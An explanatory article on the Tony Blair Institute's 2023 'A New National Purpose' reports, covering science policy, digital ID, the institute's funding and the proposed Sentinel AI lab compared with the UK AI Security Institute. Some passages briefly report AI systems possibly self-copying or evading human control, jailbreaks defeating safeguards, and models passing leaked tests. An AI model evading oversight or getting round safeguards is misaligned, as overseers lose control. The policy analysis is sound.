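# The Tony Blair Institute's 2023 "A New National Purpose" reports on AI and science

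## What are the two reports, and who was behind them?

*A New National Purpose* is the shared title of two policy reports that the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI), a London think tank, published in 2023. Both appeared under the names of Tony Blair, a former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader. The February report, subtitled *Innovation Can Power the Future of Britain*, was a plan to rebuild the British state around science and technology. The June report, subtitled *AI Promises a World-Leading Future of Britain*, extended the plan to artificial intelligence and proposed a national AI safety laboratory with the placeholder name Sentinel.

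Blair and Hague had once faced each other every week in the Commons as prime minister and leader of the opposition. Hague and Blair (2023), in *Science Is the Single Issue All Our Dreams Depend On*, explained their alliance in the Times on 22 February, the day the first report came out. They argued that a party would achieve little of what it wanted, whether a more equal society or more profitable firms, unless Britain led in science and technology, and they thought politicians were wasting their energy at the margins of tax and spending. Because research programmes outlast parliaments, Blair and Hague (2023), in *A New National Purpose*, also wanted a consensus that would survive a change of government.

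The reports were well timed. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it reached 100 million users in two months. In February 2023 Rishi Sunak's government created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Blair and Hague welcomed as a first step.

A few technical terms recur in both reports. Today's AI systems are neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. In the June report, *A New National Purpose*, Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues (2023) dated the modern boom to 2012, when a model called AlexNet showed how well such networks ran on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips developed for video games. A GPU does many small calculations at once, as neural networks require. Chips built or adapted for this work are called accelerators, and the processing power they supply is called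 compute. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

Macon-Cooney and colleagues described compute as the main driver of progress in AI, and said the amount used to train the largest models was doubling roughly every six months. Ten years at that pace is twenty doublings, or about a millionfold increase. They doubted that the rate would fully hold, but training a leading model already cost hundreds of millions of dollars, more than any university department could afford.

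### The people who wrote them

Blair and Hague signed the June report's foreword. Its title page lists Benedict Macon-Cooney, James Phillips, Luke Stanley and Tom Westgarth as authors, with seven other contributors. The February team was much the same. In *S&T*, a post announcing the first report, Phillips named Macon-Cooney, Stanley and Westgarth along with Jess Northend, Nitarshan Rajkumar and Jeegar Kakkad. He compared the pairing of Blair and Hague to Barack Obama and Mitt Romney issuing a joint report. One co-author recalled in *AI policy proposals from Tony Blair and William Hague* that the team began thinking about an AI sequel as soon as the February report was out. The series continued with a biotechnology report in January 2024, which Hague lists on his website, and one on AI in research in February 2025, which Times Higher Education covered in *Blair calls for UK to create new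 ‘global talent AI visa’* (2025).

Macon-Cooney was TBI's chief policy strategist. Phillips came from outside the think-tank world, and his experience in government explains much of what the February report says about Whitehall. He was a neuroscientist a few months out of his PhD when Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser, recruited him to Number 10 in April 2020. In an interview for Statecraft's *How to Build the British ARPA*, Phillips described his first job there as looking for weaknesses in the government's response to Covid. One was that the rules allowed only tests as sensitive as the laboratory PCR method, which officials put at 99 per cent. Phillips and the scientists he had phoned argued that speed and scale mattered just as much, since testing everyone with a 50 per cent sensitive test finds far more cases than testing a few people with a nearly perfect one. By his account,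 the argument took months to succeed because the officials who could have changed the policy lacked the training to judge it. They changed it in July, after he wrote a 20-page paper one Sunday and Cummings called the senior scientists together.

This is one participant's account, and it reflects well on him, though he also praised many of the officials he worked with. Still, the lesson he drew, that generalists cannot weigh technical advice and so fall back on procedure, recurs throughout the February report.

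### Why Britain needed a "strategic state"

Blair and Hague argued that AI, biotechnology and climate technology would decide which countries prospered. They said Britain could not match the scale of American and Chinese investment, so it had to compete on quality, as Taiwan, South Korea and Israel had done. They thought the existing state could not manage that, and proposed replacing it with a "strategic state" that was smaller in scope and more effective.

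They cited several figures as evidence of decline. Amazon spent more than $40 billion on research and development in 2020, about double the British government's annual research budget. Technology companies made up less than 5 per cent of the value of Britain's stock market, against 11 per cent in Germany and almost a third in the United States. Overseas buyers accounted for 44 per cent of the sales and flotations of British tech firms between 2011 and 2021. The last two figures overlap, because when an American company buys a British one, the British company's value adds to the American total. DeepMind, the London AI laboratory, has added to it since Google acquired the company in 2014.

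Blair and Hague mostly blamed the Treasury for the state's part in this. They wrote that it controlled research spending in detail yet appeared to employ no dedicated science and technology staff. Budgets often ran for a single year. The report that the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge submitted every five years had grown from five pages to 2,000. Their best counter-example was the Vaccine Taskforce, which bought Britain's Covid vaccines under an exemption from normal government processes.

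The example is persuasive but narrow. Funding a taskforce with a single goal, in an emergency that justified almost any cost, is very different from routinely funding a country's laboratories. The figures also don't show that Treasury habits caused the stagnation. Phillips himself told Statecraft that the planning system was the first thing to fix for short-term growth, and that research was the long-term answer. The February report also proposes planning changes, including approval within six months for critical infrastructure.

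### The science programme

Blair and Hague's main target was for Britain to lead comparable nations in public R&D spending as a share of GDP within five years. They wanted governments to treat this as a benchmark on a par with the NATO defence target. They argued that the spending would largely pay for itself, because each £1 of public research money draws in £2.50 of private money. They added that this holds for the country as a whole, not for each grant, and that the returns take time. The recent rise in research budgets was also smaller than it seemed, because £6 billion of it covered the cost of European programmes that Britain had previously paid for through the EU.

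*A New National Purpose* also proposed changes to research funding. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, would get core budgets lasting seven to ten years. Responsibility for monitoring research bodies would return from the Treasury to departments, and expert reviewers would replace most value-for-money tests. A new science unit at Number 10 would guide investment.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research that Phillips helped to set up, was already a small-scale model for this approach. It was based on the American agency ARPA, now DARPA, which funded the forerunner of the internet. Most public bodies begin with a business case that sets out their work years ahead. Phillips told Statecraft that ARIA's was essentially blank, and that the plan was to recruit an exceptional leadership team first and let it develop the ideas,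 with a government-appointed board taking the main responsibility for the money. Labour, then in opposition, wanted the agency to have a set mission. Phillips replied that if anyone knew what the mission should be, UKRI could already carry it out.

ARIA lacked money. Its budget averaged £200 million a year, which Blair and Hague put at one-twentieth of DARPA's and about one-fortieth of what the United States spends on all its agencies of this type. America has roughly five times Britain's population, so the fortyfold gap is nearer eightfold per head. Blair and Hague asked for a much bigger budget without naming a sum. In 2024 Phillips expected ARIA to reach £400 million a year in 2025 and still considered its small size the greatest danger to it. If it had little to show after ten years, when a minister may close it without new legislation, nobody would know whether the idea had failed or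 the agency had funded too few projects.

The Statecraft interviewer asked Phillips why taxpayers should trust a hand-picked group for a decade. He answered that conventional oversight often destroys the value it is meant to protect, for instance by making researchers declare years in advance what they will find worth studying. This is a fair criticism of audit, but it is weaker evidence that expert judgement would do better, and experts in a small field tend to know the people they are judging. Blair and Hague suggested bringing in reviewers from abroad as a safeguard.

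They also wanted new kinds of institution. Citing a review by the Nobel laureate Paul Nurse, Phillips said that around 80 per cent of British research outside business goes through universities, compared with 45 to 60 per cent in similar countries. The February report proposed a network of "Lovelace Disruptive Innovation Laboratories", named after the mathematician Ada Lovelace, where scientists and engineers would work together on technologies too immature for the market. Its examples were Bell Labs, Xerox PARC and DeepMind.

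Two further reforms concerned what happens after a discovery. University technology transfer offices, which negotiate the university's share when an academic starts a company, would have to finish negotiating within three months and choose one of three simple terms: ordinary shares, a small royalty, or a small cut when the company is sold. Pension funds would have to merge and invest more at home. Britain had over 5,300 defined-benefit schemes, averaging £330 million each. In 2021 the Canadian public pension fund put £300 million into a single British company, while the whole British pension system put £190 million into private equity and growth capital. Blair and Hague would have kept the capital-gains tax exemption only for very large funds that invested part of their money in Britain. The size threshold is £20 billion in the report's summary but £25 billion in its main text.

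### Digital ID and the reception

The Times devoted its lead editorial to the February report. Coverage elsewhere focused mainly on one recommendation, digital identity. Hughes (2023), in *Blair and Hague unite in push for new ‘digital IDs’*, counted more than 40 proposals but led with digital identity, as the BBC and the Daily Mail did. Blair had tried to introduce identity cards as prime minister, and Computer Weekly's *Tony Blair and William Hague call for a remade strategic state* predicted that the new proposal would revive old disputes.

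Blair and Hague proposed a single digital ID system for all residents, with a digital wallet on the phone to prove age, qualifications or the right to work. They wanted it decentralised, and pointed to zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets a person prove a fact, such as being over 18, without sharing the underlying record. Big Brother Watch (2023), a civil-liberties group, agreed that Britain should lead in technology but called the scheme a revival of failed plans for a "database state". Its director, Silkie Carlo, told the BBC that the scheme would be among the biggest assaults on privacy, according to Think Digital Partners' *Sir Tony Blair calls for digital IDs as part of technology revolution* (2023). O'Grady (2023), in *Blair and Hague’s ‘digital ID’ scheme will leave us all vulnerable*, did not trust the British state to build a working system or keep it secure.

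The cryptography limits what a shopkeeper or landlord learns during a check, which addresses only part of the critics' concern. Blair and Hague also wanted government to use the system to understand people's needs and offer help before they applied, and they proposed a law to encourage agencies to share data. Offering help this way depends on linking people's records, which the critics feared.

The argument over digital ID has continued since the report. In September 2025 the government announced a digital ID that would be compulsory for right-to-work checks by 2029. A petition against it drew nearly three million signatures, the fourth-largest total in British history according to Statewatch's *Joint briefing on the do not introduce digital ID cards*. When a citizens' assembly on digital ID was expected, Big Brother Watch said ministers should not use one to manufacture consent.

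The research world paid more attention to the science. Times Higher Education's *End Treasury meddling and restructure UKRI, say Blair and Hague* (2023) covered the Treasury, the funding councils and the plan to scrap the government's assessment of university teaching. It also misattributed to Blair and Hague a sentence about science as "our primary productive force", which they had quoted from Xi Jinping, China's president. An opinion piece from the Harvard Kennedy School (2023) welcomed the common ground between old rivals. Two weeks after the launch, the government published its own science framework, which the Royal Society (2023), Britain's national academy of sciences, praised. The Tony Blair Institute thought Sunak's phrase "our new national mission" echoed the report. The resemblance is real, but it is weak evidence of influence because both parties were already promising more for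 research by then.

### Who pays for the Tony Blair Institute

The longest-running dispute is over TBI's money. Larry Ellison is the founder of Oracle, an American company that sells databases and cloud computing to governments. *Larry Ellison’s £257m bet on Tony Blair*, a September 2025 investigation by Geoghegan, Bulman and Amin that the New Statesman also carried, found that Ellison's personal foundation had given or pledged at least £257 million to TBI since 2021. TBI's turnover in 2023 was $145.3 million, while Policy Exchange and the Institute for Public Policy Research, two well-known British rivals, had incomes of around £4.3 million. TBI describes Ellison as one of many major funders, but *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) called his foundation the primary one.

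Oracle has a stake in what TBI recommends. It has earned £1.1 billion from the British public sector since the start of 2022, and Ellison has publicly urged governments to unify their data for AI, citing NHS records as an example. Geoghegan and colleagues interviewed 29 current and former TBI staff, most of them anonymously. Some described joint retreats with Oracle and work that felt like "tech sales", and one former senior adviser called the two organisations "inseparable" on tech policy. In an August 2024 paper, TBI said there were good reasons to build new NHS records on a system that Oracle already ran. Geoghegan and colleagues also reported that Westgarth, who helped write the reports, later worked inside DSIT on the government's AI plan while TBI paid his salary.

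TBI replied that it and Oracle are separate entities and that it "does not advocate for Oracle's commercial interests". Macon-Cooney has said there is no conflict of interest and that donations are ringfenced.

Ellison was already funding TBI when the February report appeared. One of the report's recommendations, to replace the NHS's planned federation of local databases with a single national health-data system, is close to what he later advocated. The report does not mention him or Oracle. Other parts do not favour an American supplier, especially the call for sovereign AI systems, which Blair and Hague wanted the state to develop with British firms. The investigators documented that Ellison's business gains if governments take TBI's general advice, which readers could not have learned from the February report. They did not claim that he dictated either report, and they suggested nothing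 illegal.

The criticism widened in September 2026, when Amin and Geoghegan (2026), in *Tony Blair Institute’s $25,000 corporate network “smells like cash for access”*, reported from internal documents that companies including Amazon, Microsoft and BP belonged to a TBI network. Its fees start at $25,000 a year, and its benefits include "networking" at party conferences. TBI was hosting 21 events at that month's Labour conference, and some 14 ministers were due to speak at its events. Bright (2026), in *Tony Blair Institute Brings Gas-Guzzling Tech Giants to Labour Conference*, criticised the technology companies that sponsored some of the events. TBI denied doing anything improper and compared the network to the sponsorship any organisation uses to cover event costs. Days later a source alleged that one company had paid £500,000 to join. Geoghegan (2026), in *Tony’s minor tantrum*, published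 TBI's response, in which it accused the reporters of "a partisan anti-TBI agenda" and declined to engage further.

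## What was Sentinel, and how close does the AI Security Institute come to it?

Sentinel combined two ideas from the February report. The first was a multilateral scientific effort, led by Britain, to keep AI under liberal democratic control. Blair and Hague feared a "race to the bottom" in which AI advanced faster than anyone could oversee it. They modelled the effort on the International Space Station, the particle physics laboratory CERN, and ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France. The second idea was an elite public laboratory in Britain, similar to OpenAI or DeepMind, that would give the state its own expertise and technology.

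Phillips wrote about democratic control in an essay, *Securing Liberal Democratic Control of AGI through UK Leadership*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. By June the two ideas had become one proposal. Blair and Hague now wanted Britain to start the laboratory at once and invite allies to join, without waiting for them to agree.

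*A New National Purpose* said that many of the leading AI companies had behaved very responsibly so far, but gave several reasons not to count on this continuing: competition pushes safety down a company's list of priorities, a company that controlled advanced AI could become more powerful than the state, and officials lacked the expertise to scrutinise the companies' work. A public laboratory would directly address the lack of expertise. It would do little about competition or corporate power unless it also had some power over the companies, and the proposal was vaguer about that.

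### The design

Blair and Hague gave Sentinel three objectives: to develop ways to test advanced models, to develop ways to understand their inner workings, and to devise regulation alongside this research. The work included developing methods for containing a dangerous model. It also included deciding which tests to keep secret, because a published test can end up in a later model's training data, and that model may then pass without being safe.

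Sentinel was also supposed to keep Britain and its partners close to the cutting edge in understanding AI, without pushing the frontier forward itself. For example, it might judge whether superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, was likely within two years, and help coordinate a slowdown.

Lastly, Sentinel would fund alternatives to large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Blair and Hague expected companies to concentrate on whatever sold best, so they wanted the state to look for algorithms that were easier to understand and control, and that might match the commercial models if built at full scale.

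This last aim is hard to reconcile with staying behind the frontier. An interpretable system that matched the best commercial models would be a frontier system, and Sentinel would have to train it, at great expense, to find out whether it matched them. The report allows this, since it rules out advancing capabilities only "absent safety improvements", but any AI company could claim to be making such improvements.

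Companies would first pledge to share their code and other details with Sentinel. If enough countries supported the scheme, the pledge could become a legal duty, and international legislation could make membership compulsory for companies above a certain size. Blair and Hague also suggested letting companies that cooperated train on public data. Member governments could also refuse to buy powerful models that Sentinel hadn't evaluated. This is probably the most practical of these ideas, because a government can set the terms of its own purchases without a treaty, but it wouldn't cover models that companies kept for their own use.

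The report also set out four "red lines", conditions without which Sentinel would probably fail:

- enough money to work at the cutting edge, with DeepMind's budget of about £1 billion a year as the reference point
- freedom from normal government procedures, on the model of ARIA
- a technical expert in charge, such as the head of a leading industry laboratory
- strong information security, to stop hostile actors from stealing dangerous models and to keep the models themselves contained

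Blair and Hague argued that having no laboratory would be better than funding one too small to matter globally. Phillips went further on security in a Spectator article, calling for "kill switches" around advanced models and suggesting a cap on the computing power used to train them.

Sentinel would at first promote good practice in the top laboratories. Within five years, by June 2028, it would serve as the international regulator for AI. Britain would charge other members no premium and would promise not to use membership as leverage in unrelated negotiations, as Blair and Hague thought the EU had done with its Horizon research programme.

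### Is regulation research?

Blair and Hague argued that AI lacks the settled science most regulators can rely on, such as knowledge of how much load a bridge's steel will bear, because researchers keep discovering new abilities in existing models. Nobody can write a complete list of checks in advance, so whoever regulates AI must also study it. Blair and Hague put this as "regulation is research; research is regulation", and said policymakers had barely noticed the point.

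The claim that regulation needs research has held up well. In November 2023 the government set up the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. When AISI tested publicly available language models in April 2024, it found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions, could defeat their safeguards. Those models would have complied with a law that merely required developers to include safeguards, and it took an experiment to show that the safeguards didn't work.

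Research can show that a model is dangerous, but it works as regulation only if someone is required to act on the result. Some useful rules, such as a duty to report accidents or protection for whistleblowers, need little new science.

Combining the two jobs also creates a conflict of interest, because a research laboratory needs the companies' goodwill to get access to their models, while a regulator must be willing to penalise them. Blair and Hague partly recognised this. They wanted a code of conduct for industry experts on secondment to government, to limit the risk that companies would capture their regulators, though they insisted it should not be onerous. They could reasonably reply that a regulator without its own researchers would also be open to capture, because it would depend on the companies to explain their technology. In the UK, they proposed a separate AI regulator that would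 work in tandem with Sentinel. They were less clear about Sentinel's international role, describing it in one sentence as the "brain" of a regulator and in the next as providing the regulatory function itself.

The report's two comparisons are also in tension. Blair and Hague said Sentinel would loosely resemble CERN and the regulator would work like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). CERN pools its members' money to build machines that none of them would build alone. Its founding convention requires it to make its results public, but Sentinel would have had to keep many of its results secret. CERN also has no commercial rivals, whereas AI companies already own the best equipment in their field and employ most of the best researchers.

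The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. Its inspectors measure uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make, whereas an AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. The agency's inspections are also based on a treaty that almost every country has joined, while Sentinel would have started with volunteers in the hope that legislation would follow.

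Even so, one body can do some of both jobs. The IAEA has its own laboratories, which analyse the samples its inspectors collect, and it promotes nuclear energy as well as policing it. But it doesn't design reactors in competition with the companies whose fuel it inspects. Sentinel might have come close to that, since it would have developed its own AI while examining other developers' code. Testing models and advising governments fit together in one institution, but the search for new kinds of AI would have been safer elsewhere, perhaps at ARIA.

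### The Alan Turing Institute

Sentinel was to take over the AI work of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. Blair and Hague wrote that the Turing had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge". They did not think lack of money fully excused this, because EleutherAI, an open-source research group, and Mila, a Montreal institute, had made real progress on fairly small budgets. They also complained that the Turing's recent AI strategy hardly mentioned large language models or AGI. They thought reform would not work because catching up would require replacing too many people. The Turing would keep its work on digital twins, computer models that mirror a physical object or system.

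Air Street Press' *AI and the Future of Britain*, based on an investor's notes for a panel at the report's launch, called the criticism of the Turing and similar bodies much needed. Sir Adrian Smith, the Turing's director, told Times Higher Education that the comments were "ill-informed" and that TBI had not consulted widely. He said the Turing had succeeded in applying AI to national problems and bringing experts together, and that the government should invest more in AI research.

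Smith responded to a complaint about frontier research by talking about applying AI, so he did not address the main criticism. But that criticism was not really specific to the Turing. Times Higher Education cited an analysis which found that DeepMind had produced the vast majority of the top AI papers by UK-based researchers in 2020. If so, British universities as a whole had fallen behind a single company, and closing one institute's AI programme would not have changed that.

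The government did not adopt the proposal. It left the Turing in place and put its own frontier AI work into a new body. The Turing later came under pressure for other reasons. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, pressed it to make defence and national security its priority, and its chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her resignation that September. By November 2026 an academic review had found the institute on the right trajectory after a turbulent period, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026).

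### Comparing Sentinel with AISI

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government unit formed in 2023. AISI's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, used reasoning similar to the case for Sentinel. It argued that governments could not regulate AI effectively until they understood it better, and that the institute's evidence would provide a foundation for international governance. The table compares the June 2023 design for Sentinel with AISI in late 2026.

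| | Sentinel, as proposed | AISI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | About £1 billion a year as the reference point | £66 million a year, plus priority use of public supercomputers |
| Staff | Leading scientists under a technical head | More than 100 technical staff under a former government adviser |
| Legal powers | None at first, with legal duties on companies later | None over AI companies |
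| Access to models | Code and other details | Testing before release, by agreement |
| Research beyond testing | Interpretability, containment and new kinds of AI | Alignment, control and safeguards |
| International membership | Open to other countries | None, but agreements with similar institutes |
| Regulatory role | International regulatory function within five years | Advice to governments |

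The AI Security Institute's £66 million is about one-fifteenth of the DeepMind figure. The real gap is smaller, because DeepMind's budget had to cover computing as well as salaries, while AISI has priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, although it shares this with other users. AISI may also receive more money. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) described a further £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but did not give AISI's share.

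Leading companies let AISI test their models before release, and the prime minister relies on its advice, even though it is too small to be worth having by Blair and Hague's own standard. That standard suited a laboratory that would train frontier models itself, which costs far more than testing them.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, is a technology investor and founder who previously advised a prime minister on AI. He is not the technical expert the report called for, but the institute's research directors come closer. Chris Summerfield runs a laboratory at Oxford, and Pawan Mudigonda was a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

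The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it was designed "like a startup in the government", but it lacks the independence of ARIA, which Parliament created through a dedicated Act. AISI belongs to a government department, DSIT, which ministers can reorganise. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government decided to close DSIT, according to Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* (2026). At the end of November, AISI's website still named DSIT as its parent.

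Ministers can also change AISI's emphasis, as they did when they renamed it in 2025. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* criticised the accompanying partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, and warned that weaknesses in frontier AI could themselves threaten national security. Kyle wrote in a letter to Parliament about AISI that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. AISI's research supports him, since it still studies whether AI systems could copy themselves or evade human control, but this doesn't address AI Now's objection to the military partnership.

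#### Access without legal powers

The most important difference between Sentinel and the AI Security Institute (AISI) is that AISI cannot make a company hand over a model. AISI has traced its pre-release testing to a voluntary agreement at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, so a company can decline. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, Burnham faced a question in the Commons about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The American government can also cut off access, and Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* describes the alarm abroad when it did so with Anthropic's Fable. AISI still has some access. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models,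 after work with developers and the US government.

Sentinel would also have started with voluntary pledges. Blair and Hague expected legal duties to follow, but in Britain they haven't. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies building the most powerful models, and Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* urged Burnham to keep that promise. The Tony Blair Institute itself became more cautious, and its *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommended a narrow bill building on the companies' existing commitments.

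Pressure for more has grown in Parliament. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a letter published by UK Parliament asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) asked whether AISI itself was still fit for purpose. In September 2026, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that AISI had taken almost two months to confirm a request for a meeting. The *New National Purpose* reports proposed shielding bodies like AISI from Whitehall's procedures, but said much less about how Parliament would hold them to account.

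#### Research and advice

Besides testing models, the AI Security Institute studies alignment, which means getting AI to behave as its developers intend, and control, which means limiting the harm from a model that doesn't. It offers more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers and gives away its testing software. None of the research areas it lists involves building new kinds of AI, so it avoids the conflict of interest that Sentinel would have faced.

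The AI Security Institute comes closest to Sentinel as an adviser. On 29 November 2026 its two most senior officials warned the prime minister, in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. Burnham read out their conclusion, which was that they believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it (transcript in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The same article attributed to the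 letter a statement that self-improving AI had "come a lot closer in recent months", but in the transcript those are Burnham's own words.

*AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reported the figures behind the warning. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. AISI describes this set of tests as narrow, so the trend may not hold for other kinds of work.

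This is much like the early warning Blair and Hague wanted from Sentinel. But the passages Burnham read out give no date for when AI might move beyond human control, and AISI has no way to coordinate a slowdown.

#### An international role

Countries cannot join the AI Security Institute, but it works with similar institutes abroad. In May 2026 it agreed to share evaluation methods and findings with its Australian counterpart. The Tony Blair Institute had also come to favour this kind of arrangement, and recommended working through the international network of safety institutes.

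Burnham has since given AISI a larger role. The day after the letter, the Prime Minister's Office said he would open its expertise to other countries, and that it would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. One of his principles is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. He told MPs that those experts might work inside the companies.

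If the G20 adopted standards that AISI had drafted, the institute would be doing some of the work that Blair and Hague planned for the "brain" of an international regulator, but no regulator would exist to enforce the standards. Burnham has so far asked the companies to cooperate. Giving outside experts a right to inspect the companies' work would require national laws or a treaty.

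## What did the reports mean by sovereign AI, and what was built?

Sovereign AI means AI that a state controls, or can rely on without a foreign supplier's consent. Blair and Hague wanted Britain to have its own models, computing power and expertise. A country can have any of these without the others. For instance, Britain could run a Chinese model on American chips in a public data centre without anyone in government understanding the model.

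### From owning models to understanding them

In February 2023, Blair and Hague wanted the state to own AI models. They expected systems like ChatGPT to support much of the work of public services, and argued that depending completely on outside suppliers would put national security and the economy at risk. The government would start by buying general-purpose models from a consortium of British firms, while the proposed public laboratory built up the state's own knowledge. It would also use some public supercomputing capacity to train language models for government. They warned that Britain might have only a few months to act, because private companies were already spending billions of dollars.

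Four months later, Blair and Hague asked for much less. Sentinel would mainly assess the most advanced models. They now wanted the state to fund only one language model, an open-science model for researchers similar to Bloom, which an international group had trained on a French public supercomputer. They noted that an open-source version of Meta's LLaMA had cost £1.5 million to train. Researchers would pay less than £40 an hour to use the British model on an access-controlled server, and would get access to more powerful models through agreements with the companies that made them.

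By Blair and Hague's own figures, training a leading model cost at least a hundred times as much as the research model, which may explain why the ambition shrank. British suppliers were also scarce. In February 2023, Blair and Hague had named Graphcore, a Bristol chip designer, as a possible source of sovereign chips. By June, they were complaining that British AI depended too heavily on the American-owned Google DeepMind. The Japanese company SoftBank bought Graphcore in 2024.

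Much of the new emphasis was on expertise. Blair and Hague asked for at least £2 billion a year for ARIA, about ten times its budget, and trusted it to spend much of the money on AI without being told to. They also wanted more and better-paid AI doctorates, and "polymath fellowships" that would pay, for example, a synthetic biologist to spend two years learning AI properly.

A state with this expertise can regulate better and bargain harder with suppliers, but it still can't keep a service running if the supplier withdraws the model. Blair and Hague had described this danger in February.

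### The compute arithmetic

Blair and Hague's main evidence of weakness was that Britain supplied only 1.3 per cent of the combined power of the Top 500, a ranking of the world's supercomputers, in November 2022. Finland and Italy each supplied more. The comparison is a little unfair, because both countries hosted large machines that the EU had partly funded and researchers across Europe shared. The Top 500 also leaves out most of the private data centres where companies train AI.

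The government had already commissioned experts to study the problem in the Future of Compute review. In February, before the review was published in March, Blair and Hague urged ministers to carry out its recommendations in full. By June they thought it far too modest. It proposed 3,000 accelerators for a national AI Research Resource, but they wanted 30,000, roughly the number they believed OpenAI had used to train a single model. The review also proposed an exascale computer by 2026, but they wanted that capacity within a year, rented if necessary.

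Blair and Hague argued that the 2026 machine would let the whole British state train about one model of GPT-4's size, four years after OpenAI had done it. An exascale computer does at least 10^18 calculations a second, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25. At that rate, the training would take 2 × 10^7 seconds, or roughly eight months with the machine doing nothing else. But exascale ratings assume very precise arithmetic. AI training tolerates rougher arithmetic, which the same chips do many times faster, so the comparison understated what the machine could do. Blair and Hague were right that it would have had many other users.

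They argued for urgency on the grounds that training compute was doubling every six months, but other figures in the two reports imply quite different rates. In February they wrote that training compute had grown 10-billion-fold since 2010. In June they wrote that GPT-4 had used about 200 times as much as AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a Go champion in 2016. That is between seven and eight doublings in about six years.

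| Basis | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth since 2010 (February report) | About 5 months | Tens of millions |
| Stated rate (June report) | 6 months | About 1 million (2^20) |
| AlphaGo to GPT-4 (June report) | About 9 months | About 7,000 |
| Moore's law (June report) | 24 months | 32 |

"A New National Purpose" used Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for computer chips, to make a cautious estimate of how much cheaper training the same model would become. The AlphaGo comparison depends on just two models and probably understates the trend, because AlphaGo was unusually large for its time.

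The six-month doubling rate held up well for at least the first two years. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 calculations. That is about 24 times the total for GPT-4, which was released 28 months earlier. Doubling every six months over that period would give a factor of 25. The millionfold forecast runs to 2033, so it is too early to judge.

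### Rules for large users of compute

Blair and Hague also criticised the Future of Compute review for paying too little attention to governing the compute it wanted to buy. Compute is a convenient thing to regulate, because a large training run needs thousands of chips, and these are harder to hide than software. They proposed three rules:

- **Tiered access.** Anyone who wanted a large share of the AI Research Resource would face more outside scrutiny and have to show responsible use.
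- **Identity checks.** Companies that rent out very large amounts of compute would have to know who their customers were, as banks do to prevent money laundering.
- **Reporting.** Laboratories would report training runs above a threshold, such as the compute used for GPT-4. Companies that supply compute for running models on a large scale would report that too.

Tiered access is the weakest of these because it covers only the public machines. A company training a far bigger model in its own data centre would avoid the extra scrutiny that university researchers would face.

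Britain has not put any of the three into law. Researchers must apply for time on the public machines, but mostly because capacity is scarce. Other governments went further. In June 2023 Blair and Hague thought the EU's draft AI Act dealt poorly with compute and that this gave Britain a chance to lead. The final Act, passed in 2024, requires developers to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model's training passes 10^25 calculations, about half of GPT-4's total. In October 2023 President Biden ordered American companies to report training runs above 10^26 calculations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

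A fixed threshold also becomes less useful over time. Blair and Hague expected the identity checks to affect only a handful of customers, but if compute keeps getting cheaper, many organisations will be able to afford a training run of GPT-4's size. Raising the threshold would keep the number of customers checked low, but better algorithms could then allow someone to train a dangerous model with less compute than the threshold. Regulators can manage this problem if they use the threshold only to decide which models to examine, and revise it often.

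### Is sovereign compute worth buying?

Blair and Hague thought the government's plans were much too small. They estimated that the state spent £200 million to £300 million a year on AI, just over 1 per cent of its research budget, and wanted spending on the scale of HS2, the high-speed railway. Even spending that much might not have kept Britain near the frontier, because a government that bought 30,000 chips in 2023 would have needed about sixteen times as much computing power two years later to keep its position.

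Most public uses of compute don't require the newest machines. Scientists, safety testers and hospitals can do a great deal with ones that are a few years behind. This is a good argument for buying public computers, but it doesn't support the February plan for the state to have its own rival to ChatGPT.

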